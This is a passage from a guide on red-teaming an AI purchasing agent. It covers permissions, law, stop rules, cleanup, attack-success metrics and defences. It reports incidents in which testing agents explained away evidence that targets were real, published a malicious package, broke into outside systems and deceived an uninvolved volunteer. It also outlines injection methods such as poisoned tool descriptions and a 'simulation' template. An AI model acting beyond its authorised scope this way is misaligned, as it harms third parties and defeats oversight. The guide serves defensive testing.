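Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In a later assessment, it withdrew part of that description. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. One model had stopped after concluding that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same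 session, it usually carried on. A test therefore shouldn't depend on the model noticing that it has left the simulation.

These models were instructed to attack something, so Aldermoor's purchasing agent is much less likely to behave this way. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the red team uses its own AI agent to look for attacks, that agent would be more like these models. But the set-up mistakes could happen in almost any test. Nobody checked the connection, somebody picked a name already in use, and the instructions described the environment wrongly.

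### Permission from each owner

The red team needs written permission for each system it attacks, from someone entitled to give it. The document should name the testers, systems, methods and dates, give a phone number that is answered at all hours, and specify who may lower a safeguard for the test. The senator raises this last point in the letter to Meta, asking how decisions to reduce a model's guardrails during evaluation are governed.

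Aldermoor's own signature covers only part of the deployment.

| System | Who can authorise the test | What the team can do without that permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host, contract server and approval prompt | Aldermoor | Nothing |
| Currency server | The outside developer | Test an imitation that the team runs |
| Commercial model | The model's developer, through its terms or a separate agreement | Use the model only as the terms allow |
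| Hosted mail service | The mail provider, for its own software | Send test messages as an ordinary correspondent, if the terms allow |
| Bank | The bank | Hold the transfer inside Aldermoor's finance system |
| A real supplier's name or mailbox | The supplier | Invent a supplier and register a domain for it |

A red team can easily attack another company's tool server by accident, because the agent will call it during ordinary work. For example, if the team plants an instruction that makes the agent send strange text to an outside currency server, that text reaches the other company's machine even though the team targeted only the agent. The host should redirect such calls to an imitation server for the length of the test.

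The team also needs to check that an invented supplier's name doesn't match someone else's domain. Irregular now plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since somebody may register a matching domain after the first check. If the team registers the domain itself, any stray message will go to the team instead of an outsider.

### Computer-misuse law and safe harbours

Laws against hacking generally turn on permission, so good intentions are no substitute for an owner's consent.

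| Jurisdiction | Main law | Position of good-faith researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | The Act as passed has no specific defence for them. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was working on one |
| United States | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act 1986 | Since 19 May 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors to decline such cases |
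| European Union | Directive 2013/40/EU, which member states put into national law | Protection varies. Belgium has allowed research under set conditions since February 2023 |

The American policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Under the British Act, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from someone who does. The basic offence also requires the person to know the access is unauthorised. It is much less clear how that requirement applies when an agent chose the target, so a team that lets an agent do this shouldn't rely on ignorance as a defence.

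A safe-harbour policy is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its products within stated rules. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al.) called on AI developers to make such promises and to stop suspending the accounts of good-faith researchers. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that companies can adopt.

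A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If the model's developer offered one, it might protect an outsider who studies the model, but it would not give anyone permission to attack the currency server or read Aldermoor's mail. A hired team needs a safe harbour less because it has a contract with the owner. Aldermoor should have a lawyer check that contract in every country where a tester, a server or an employee is located.

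### Keeping real money and data out of reach

The transfer to the canary account should be small enough that a mistake is merely annoying, and the marked contract should contain invented prices. Both need to be recorded in a sealed list that the finance director or an auditor can open later. Otherwise, the company may spend weeks investigating a transfer or contract that was part of the test.

Planted tools belong in a private registry, as one of Anthropic's incidents shows. A model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, none of which was the intended target.

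After the incidents, Anthropic wrote rules for outside partners that test its models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets them out, and most of them suit the isolated copy of Aldermoor's agent:

- The environment has no internet access by default. It can reach only the model's own interface, and the keys for that interface stay outside the environment.
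- Testers verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that the agent can complete the task by permitted means, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment.
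- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run, and ends it if the agent goes outside.

The fourth rule fits an attacking agent better than the purchasing agent. Aldermoor can't learn how the purchasing agent treats ordinary mail if it tells the agent which emails are part of a test, so the network has to enforce that agent's limits. Written limits probably help with an attacking agent. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

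Like the evidence of success, the logs should come from the host, the tool servers and the network. Anthropic tested a monitor that read its models' reasoning after the event. It would have missed the PyPI incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Irregular describes the opposite problem with ordinary security software, which raises alarms constantly during a hacking test because the test is full of suspicious activity. Aldermoor's agent is easier to monitor because it has only a handful of legitimate destinations, so a connection to any other address should raise an alarm.

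### A copy or the live system

Aldermoor plans to repeat attacks on an isolated copy and try only the best route on the live system. The live system has neglected accounts and hurried people that the copy lacks, but it also has real money and other people's data.

A copy of the agent is safe to test only if its connections to real systems and outside addresses have been cut. When the IT department clones the agent's configuration, it may also clone the credentials, which would let the copy prepare real transfers. The models in the Irregular cases were supposedly inside simulations too. Before the first test attack, a tester should confirm that the copy's credentials fail on the real finance system and that the copy can't reach an outside address.

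A live test makes sense only for a question that the team can't answer on the copy, such as whether the clerk will approve the transfer in ordinary working conditions. The team then makes one attempt at a time while somebody watches. Finance can hold the outgoing payment file until the team has checked it. This gives the company time to withdraw a bad transfer and changes nothing that the agent or the clerk sees.

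Some tests should run only on the copy, no matter how much more realistic a live test would be. These include the false bank details in the malicious-tool scenario, any attack whose effects the team can't reverse, and any attack that would expose real suppliers' data to outsiders.

### Deceiving employees

The live test is worthless if the clerk knows which email is false, so only a small group can know. At Aldermoor it could include the head of finance, somebody in IT who can stop the agent, the person responsible for data protection, and one person from human resources. The clerk's direct manager probably shouldn't know, since the manager may drop hints or, worse, watch the clerk more closely. The group also needs to hear about any report the clerk makes, so it can step in before Aldermoor reports the test to the police.

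Research on simulated phishing offers little evidence that being fooled teaches people much. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. Trained employees failed only about 2 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on one lure, while about 30% clicked on another. Whether an employee fails a single test may therefore depend more on the email than on the employee.

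*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training shown to people right after they failed a test didn't make them more resistant, and may have made them more likely to click. But employees as a group reported suspicious mail quickly and fairly accurately. Aldermoor could get more from testing what happens after the clerk raises a doubt than from testing again whether the clerk clicks.

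Deception also does harm that a click rate doesn't measure. In December 2020, the internet company GoDaddy sent its staff a test email that promised a holiday bonus, and apologised after complaints. Employees may trust the security team less after such a test, and then hesitate to report a real mistake. The rules should forbid lures about pay, dismissal, illness or family. A message about a changed bank account is realistic enough, and it imitates the fraud that Aldermoor fears.

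A company can reduce the resentment by telling all staff that tests will take place during the year, without giving dates. This may make people a little more careful than usual, but that seems acceptable, particularly because the announcement also lets the company explain in advance what it will record.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or Britain's very similar law, Aldermoor needs a lawful reason to record how the clerk behaves. Consent is a poor one, because employees can't easily refuse their employer and asking would reveal the test. Companies usually rely on their legitimate interest in security, which they have to weigh against the employee's interests. In some countries, including Germany, the works council may also have a say.

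The team should record only what it needs and set a date for deleting the records. In a department with one payments clerk, a job title identifies the person as clearly as a name, so the common advice to report by title doesn't protect them. For such a small group, the report can describe what the prompt showed and which check was missing, and leave out who clicked. The logs will also contain suppliers' names and messages, so the same limits apply to that information.

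A written rule must bar both managers and testers from blaming individuals for the result. Nobody should use it in an appraisal or a disciplinary case. On the day the test ends, somebody should tell each employee who was tested about it in person, show them the prompt as it appeared and ask what would have helped.

Outsiders are a harder case because Aldermoor can't agree on their behalf. The AISI agent used fake identities to deceive, or try to deceive, a volunteer who had no connection to the test. Aldermoor's team should not contact real suppliers under a false name. If the clerk is likely to phone a supplier to check the new account, the supplier should be an invented one whose number on file rings at the red team's desk.

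### Stopping the exercise

The rules should list the events that end a run immediately. For Aldermoor, these would include a connection to an address outside the test, a transfer to any account other than the canary, real personal data leaving the company, and signs of a distressed employee or a real intruder. A logging failure should also end the run. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that new American guidance recommends shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity.

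That guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), applies mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. An agent that obeys the red team's planted email has therefore not caused a control incident, but one that goes on to contact a stranger by itself may have. Aldermoor's stop rule should cover both cases, because the harm to a stranger is the same whether or not the email told the agent to contact them.

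Closing the agent's window may not stop it, because work it has already started can continue on a tool server and its tokens remain valid until somebody revokes them. A full stop therefore requires halting the host, revoking the agent's credentials at the mail, contract and finance systems, and blocking its network connection. If the agent still uses the shared service account, people might hesitate to revoke that account because doing so would also halt the department's other work. The IT department should issue separate credentials for the test and run a timed practice stop before the first attack. Anyone in the small group, and any tester, should be able to call the stop without asking permission.

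An attacking agent also needs a permitted way to give up. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

Limiting harm depends heavily on detection. AISI terminated all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and no system was monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days after the alert. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. If Aldermoor's test touches somebody else's system, the testers should tell the owner the same day, because the owner can check for damage that the testers can't see.

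### Cleaning up memory and configuration

The IT department should save a copy of the agent's memory, configuration and tool list before the exercise and compare them with the current versions afterwards. Likely leftovers include false notes about suppliers, an "always allow" choice the clerk made during the test, and a planted tool still on the approved list. The team must also delete the planted emails, because the agent may read them again next month. Before deleting anything, the team stores the evidence somewhere the agent can't reach.

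Testers also need to clean up between runs. AISI found that one agent had left messages, accounts and other material online, which later agents discovered and used. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted much of this material, to remove it. OpenAI says its model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Such leftovers can harm outsiders, and they spoil the results because later runs no longer start from the same position.

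Before the agent returns to normal work, the team revokes the test credentials and confirms that the usual logging and approval prompts are back on. Someone then asks the agent to prepare a payment to each supplier mentioned in the test and compares the account numbers with the finance records. The team also labels backups with the test dates, because restoring a backup made during the exercise would bring back the false account numbers.

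## How is success measured?

After the exercise, Aldermoor has the logs of a few dozen attacks. Red teams usually summarise such logs with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a stated outcome. If a planted invoice leads to a false payment in 2 of 40 attempts, the rate is 5%. To interpret that figure, the head of finance needs to know what the team counted as a success, how many tries the attacker had, and whether the agent could still do its ordinary work.

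### Four outcomes to count

| Outcome | At Aldermoor | Evidence | Why the count can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model repeats the instruction | The reply gives the canary account as the supplier's | The text of the reply | The agent may be quoting the account as a warning |
| The model issues the call | It asks the payments tool to pay the canary account | The recorded call | The server may reject it |
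| The action runs | The payments server prepares the transfer | The server's log | The clerk may refuse |
| Harm is verified | The approved transfer appears in the finance system | The finance records | The agent may have done other damage that nobody looked for |

The agent's reply is the weakest evidence of whether an attack succeeded, and it can mislead. A successful attack may include instructions to hide what the agent did. An agent may also refuse only after it has done the harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents built with two popular frameworks, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful call and then refused the request. A tester who read only the replies would have recorded those attacks as failures.

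A recorded call is better evidence, but something other than the attack may have caused it. *CT0* (2026), a report on a language model for security work, describes replaying 89 published attacks and 28 neutral controls, in which harmless text replaced the attack. In one control, about a fake FedEx message, both models tested made a call that the checker counted as a success. Aldermoor should therefore run some sessions with a clean invoice to measure how often the agent gets an account number wrong without an attack.

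How strictly success is defined can change a result by half or more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks had to make an agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user. Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. About 53% of those attempts also met the rules for the agent's final reply, so the published rate is 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant for an irreversible payment, because the user can't undo it even if they notice it.

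*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) gives a starker example from jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had a technical success rate of 40.0%, but none of the answers counted as successes contained usable harmful content. For the older GPT-4o, the technical success rate was 60.9% and the rate for usable harmful content was 45.8%. A buyer who rejected every model with a technical success rate above 30% would have rejected both and missed this difference in harm. The gap between technical success and actual harm can be just as wide for agents, as shown by the small share of verified leaks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study of malicious tools.

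### Attempts, submissions and scenarios

The competition's success rate also depends heavily on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so the second figure leaves out many failures.

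Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model, 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45%. The rate per attempt might suit a company that expects one crude malicious email a month, but a company that expects a determined fraudster should look at the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeded.

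### Why one run proves little

In the invented example of the planted invoice, the whole attack worked 3% of the time. A fraudster can send more than one invoice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.03, all n = 100 attempts fail with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the fraudster succeeds at least once about 95% of the time.

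| Chance per attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Within 50 | Within 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The same reasoning limits what a clean result can prove. If the red team tries 50 times and never succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5.8%. This is called the 95% upper bound, because at that rate 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For the twenty sessions in Aldermoor's malicious-tool scenario, the upper bound after no successes is about 14%. For the three live emails to the clerk, it is 63%, so three failures would be almost no evidence of safety. To bring the bound below 1%, the team would need 299 attempts without a success.

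The range is also wide when an attack succeeds only a few times. If it works in 3 of 20 sessions, the measured rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. *ACEA* (2026) describes an arena where attacking and defending models compete. Three runs of the same pairing produced success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, so the second run alone would have made the defence look perfect.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. With a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

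This is probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune and attacks on the other half work 6% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is 3%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken nearly all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, so the overall figure is about 50% instead of 95%. A tester should therefore directly measure success after 10 or 100 attempts. If the budget doesn't allow that, the formula gives a rough idea, but only for attackers who don't learn from their failures.

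### Attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responds and revises the next attempt. A defence can perform extremely well in a static test and still be useless against an adaptive attacker.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and human testers found hundreds of ways past them.

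*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from April 2026. An attacking model had hundreds of rounds to extract secrets, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lasted longer but also leaked them, so a test that stopped early might have rated it as safe.

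In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested newer models against a stronger attacker (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). They set sixteen copies of an attacking model to work on each of 100 scenarios. The copies worked in teams of two, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Each could query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. The attack succeeded if the target's next response called a particular tool unrelated to the user's request, with almost exactly the right inputs.

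| Model under attack | Broken within 150 queries by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Broken within 150 queries by Gemini 4 Argon | Broken within 320 queries by Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The weaker attacker had a measured success rate of zero against Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, but an equally capable attacker sometimes succeeded. (Another table by Kurakin and colleagues puts the weaker attacker's rate at 0.9% instead of zero.) The extra queries also helped more than repetition alone would. If every query had the same chance of success, a 13% success rate after 150 queries would grow to about 26% after 320, but the measured rate was 34%. Chance could explain part of that gap, since there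 were only 100 scenarios, but the result is consistent with an attacker that learns from earlier queries.

These rates don't show how often Argon would pay a fraudster. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. They also chose harmless goals, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a request about tutoring, so that a model couldn't pass by recognising a dangerous action. This is a sensible way to test whether a model obeys the wrong person, but a real attack on Aldermoor would have to request a payment, which the model might treat with more suspicion.

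A report should therefore state both how many attempts the attacker had and how freely they could adapt them. "No successes in 150 attempts" is a much stronger result if a capable attacker revised every attempt than if the attacker sent the same email 150 times.

### DecodingTrust-Agent and the cost of usefulness

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, includes a defence that stopped every attack on one set of document questions but scored zero for usefulness, even without an attack. Testers need to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, both to expose this kind of defence and to find out how much other defences reduce the agent's usefulness.

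DecodingTrust-Agent, published in May 2026, measures both. Chen and colleagues built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and wrote 6,682 tasks. Of these, 2,806 were ordinary work. In 1,998, an outsider tried to misuse the agent through an email, a tool or some other source, and in 1,878 the user was the attacker. After each attack task, a program checked the state of the simulated service, for example whether the PayPal copy held an unauthorised transaction.

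| Agent framework and model | Outsider's attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 80.8% |
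| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.3% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, seems safer than five of the others, but it completed little more than a third of its ordinary tasks. It often complied with an attack but failed to complete it, so a more capable model that complied as often would do more damage. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate and nearly the highest task completion rate, so security and usefulness don't always conflict. The researchers call Claude Code the most robust agent against both kinds of attacker, but according to their own table, it isn't the most robust against outsiders.

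An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to break an agent running GPT-5.1 (November 2025), and the researchers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks, unchanged, against every other agent. The comparison is fair in the sense that every agent faced the same text. But it may exaggerate the weakness of models closely related to GPT-5.1, and it probably understates what an attacker could do to the others by adapting to them.

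### Results for the newest models

The best-known series of tests with human attackers comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its first large public competition for agents, held with the UK AI Security Institute, in which outsiders competed for prize money by trying to make agents break their rules. Anthropic and other developers then used a benchmark drawn from those attacks. By 2026, according to TechFeed, Claude models did so well that their scores no longer distinguished them, and a new benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks replaced that benchmark. The new one grew out of the successor competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe.

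Developers publish such results in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with results for later models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report on the tracker.

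| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% |
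| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The scenarios may have changed between July and December, so small differences between the two groups aren't meaningful. Differences within each group are more informative. Models from the same year can differ by a factor of ten or more, and the two open-weight models did far worse than the closed ones.

The newest model's score doesn't apply to a company that runs an older model, and old results aren't evidence that every current model is easy to fool. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave figures for its newer GPT-6 Sol of 97.13% for indirect injection and 99.99% for direct injection. The remaining 2.87% for indirect injection can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the tests differ.

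Attack success rates depend on the setting as much as on the model. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker targeting Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. When professional testers attacked the model's browser agent, the rate was 31% before safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones users meet, up to 2.3% could still be vulnerable.

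No list of test attacks is a random sample of possible attacks. Anthropic commissioned an outside test of the automated reviewer in Claude Code, with 72 scenarios run ten times each, and none of the attacks worked. If the 720 runs are treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked the same product and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. Using a web page that contained no harmful requests, he led the agent to write a harmless script and run it in a folder where he had planted a file that the script would load. The 0.4% bound was fair for attacks like those in the test, but Rehberger's attack was of a different kind.

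### What people find and what programs find

Rehberger's attack suggests why companies still pay human testers. He noticed that an agent could do damage while following only its user's instructions, whereas most automated attackers search for better wording within a scenario somebody has already written. People in the public competition also found reusable attack templates. One, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four of the five most general templates each came from a single participant, so a human test's result can depend on whether one particular person takes part.

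Programs are more persistent. The Google DeepMind swarm could make up to 32,000 queries against one model, and a company can rerun the same program after every update. The strongest attacker also found phrasing that made the unwanted call look like a step the user's task required. But automated attackers can still be weak. Kurakin and colleagues ran an existing open-source attacker against Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios. Their own method succeeded in 6 of 80 within 25 queries, but the difference could easily be luck. They also note that attackers trained by trial and error tend to produce very similar attacks.

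OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) argues that existing red-teaming methods can't keep pace with new models, and that OpenAI's latest models had already reached the ceiling of the common tests. The company therefore trained a model to attack its other models. Those limits are a good reason to automate, but they don't show that human testers have run out of ideas. Kurakin and colleagues say human red-teaming may be near saturation because attacks from the competition now work on recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. But those are old attacks replayed against new models, and a person who could study a new model and adapt might do much better, as the program did.

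| | Human testers | Automated attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most useful for | Finding a new route or a mistaken assumption | Trying many variations of a known route |
| Repeatable | Hardly, since people learn and leave | Largely, if the program and model versions stay fixed |
| Main blind spot | Limited time, uneven skill | Scenarios that nobody wrote |
| At Aldermoor | Noticing that the currency tool can carry prices out | Testing hundreds of versions of a planted invoice |

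Aldermoor can first have people find a path, then use a program to estimate how often that path works. The people should also see the program's failures, since a near miss may give them an idea.

### What a benchmark leaves out about one company

A single attack success rate is weak evidence of how secure a model is, as two tests of Gemini 3.6 Flash show. Argon's swarm succeeded against it in 99% of the researchers' own scenarios, while attacks in the smaller test succeeded in only 6 of 80 cases. The smaller test used harmful goals, a weaker attacker, fewer queries and Google's full set of defences.

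In DecodingTrust-Agent, the same attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in one framework and 35.6% in another. Attacks on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 7.1% of the time in finance and 56.0% in coding. A purchasing agent shares some tasks with both a finance agent and an office assistant, so no average over 14 fields of work will match its mix of tasks.

Benchmarks can also give attackers advantages they wouldn't have in practice. In the competition, attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which call they had to cause. A fraudster who writes to Aldermoor knows neither, and might not even know that an agent reads the mail. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. A fraudster who corresponds with the purchasing department for three weeks gets more than one turn, so the bound doesn't apply.

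Vendors' benchmarks need to be read with particular care. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests long office tasks and checks the outcome with fixed rules, which is better than having a model judge it. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, also claims that it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim is now out of date, because Gray Swan has since reported a 2.5% success rate against the same model.

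No benchmark includes Aldermoor's clerk, its service account or its stored notes on suppliers. A low score can help the company choose a model, but the company still has to test the agent it runs. Some of that test's findings won't be rates. Yang and colleagues' June 2026 framework separates infrastructure findings into verified flaws, flaws inferred from a version number, and weaker inferences. It tests a running agent by checking the replies for a canary string, and it limits the cost of each test with rules for when to stop. These are good practices, but the framework also combines its findings into one security score. Aldermoor should ignore that score, because an unlocked contract server and a 3% injection rate can't be usefully averaged.

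The team also has to keep the search for an attack separate from the measurement. If it rewrites the currency tool's description after every failed session, the twenty sessions aren't repetitions of one attack, and the interval calculated earlier doesn't apply. It should first refine the text on the copy, recording how many tries that took, then freeze the text and run the twenty sessions. An illustrative result might read: "After 140 trial versions, the final description made the agent store the canary account in 3 of 20 fresh sessions (95% interval 3% to 38%). In 2 of those 3 cases, a later session proposed a payment to the canary account. With the clean tool, the agent finished 19 of 20 ordinary tasks and stored no false account." The entry should also give the date, the model version, the tool list and the active safeguards, since a change to any of them could change the rate.

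## Which controls limit the damage, and how is a fix retested?

Suppose the red team has shown that a poisoned description of the currency tool can put a false account number into the agent's memory. Aldermoor could remove the tool, but the next attacker might use an invoice or a document in the contract archive. Pinned tool versions, stricter server logins and better approval prompts each help mainly against one route. Aldermoor should probably start with controls that limit what an attacker can do with the agent, however they reached it.

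### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) summarises six months of testing by the company's AI Red Team on agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually found some of the same four weaknesses: the agent had no access control, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted its outbound connections, and it could read secrets in plain text. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how often each weakness occurred, so the list is more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating how common these weaknesses are.

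Missing access control was the most common problem. Several agents held an individual user's credentials but answered anyone with access to the company network. Aldermoor can limit its agent to the clerk and the head of purchasing, which would stop a warehouse worker from asking it for contracts. NVIDIA's testers found that agents were much harder to attack when they ignored strangers. However, colleagues who occasionally need the agent would have to ask for access. Limiting access also does not protect against a malicious invoice, because the clerk who asks the agent to read it is a legitimate user.

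The agent's permissions should also match those of the person it is serving. If the agent used that person's rights instead of the shared service account, a trainee who borrowed it could see only what trainees may see. Every tool server would then have to identify the user behind each request, which takes work to set up, and the agent could do less for junior staff. This protection is weak when the user has broad rights, and it doesn't settle whose rights apply when the agent runs on a schedule.

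A sandbox limits the damage from code that an agent runs. Aldermoor's agent doesn't need to run commands, so it is best not to give it a tool for that. A coding agent does need one, and NVIDIA recommends running it in an isolated environment with a short list of permitted commands. The list alone is weak protection, because a permitted command that runs tests or installs a package can run any code that an attacker has put in the tests or package. Even an agent that can only write files may change a settings file that another program later executes. So the sandbox should restrict where the agent can write, although this makes installing software and editing shared files less convenient. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing its legitimate tools, so a sandboxed purchasing agent could still prepare a false payment.

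Denying outbound connections by default limits the agent to listed addresses. This prevents stolen data from being sent directly to an attacker's server and stops the attacker from controlling the agent's machine remotely. It slowed NVIDIA's testers, who had to do everything through the agent itself. Somebody has to maintain the list, and the agent can't look at a new supplier's website until that person adds it. Data can still leave through a permitted destination, such as Aldermoor's currency server.

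Data can also leave through the chat window. NVIDIA's testers couldn't send stolen credentials over the restricted network, so they led agents step by step into displaying them in the conversation. A secret is safer if the agent never holds it. A separate program can keep the credential and add it to requests the agent has already written, or issue a token that expires when the task ends. An attacker then can't take the credential and use it later, but can still misuse the agent's access while the task is running. Either method takes more setup than putting a password in a configuration file, and an expired token may interrupt a long task.

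### Hard limits on irreversible actions

Aldermoor also needs a limit in the payments server, because none of these controls checks whether a payment is sensible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend hard constraints of this kind, which an agent can't override, as well as ways to reverse its actions.

Making an action reversible often disrupts work less than forbidding it. The finance system could hold transfers until the end of the day, and the contract archive could move deleted files to a folder that the agent can't empty. The first delays payments, and the second takes extra storage. A limit can fail because it restricts the wrong thing. A cap of €5,000 per transfer doesn't prevent twenty transfers of €4,900, so the server has to check the total as well.

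### CaMeL, which separates planning from reading

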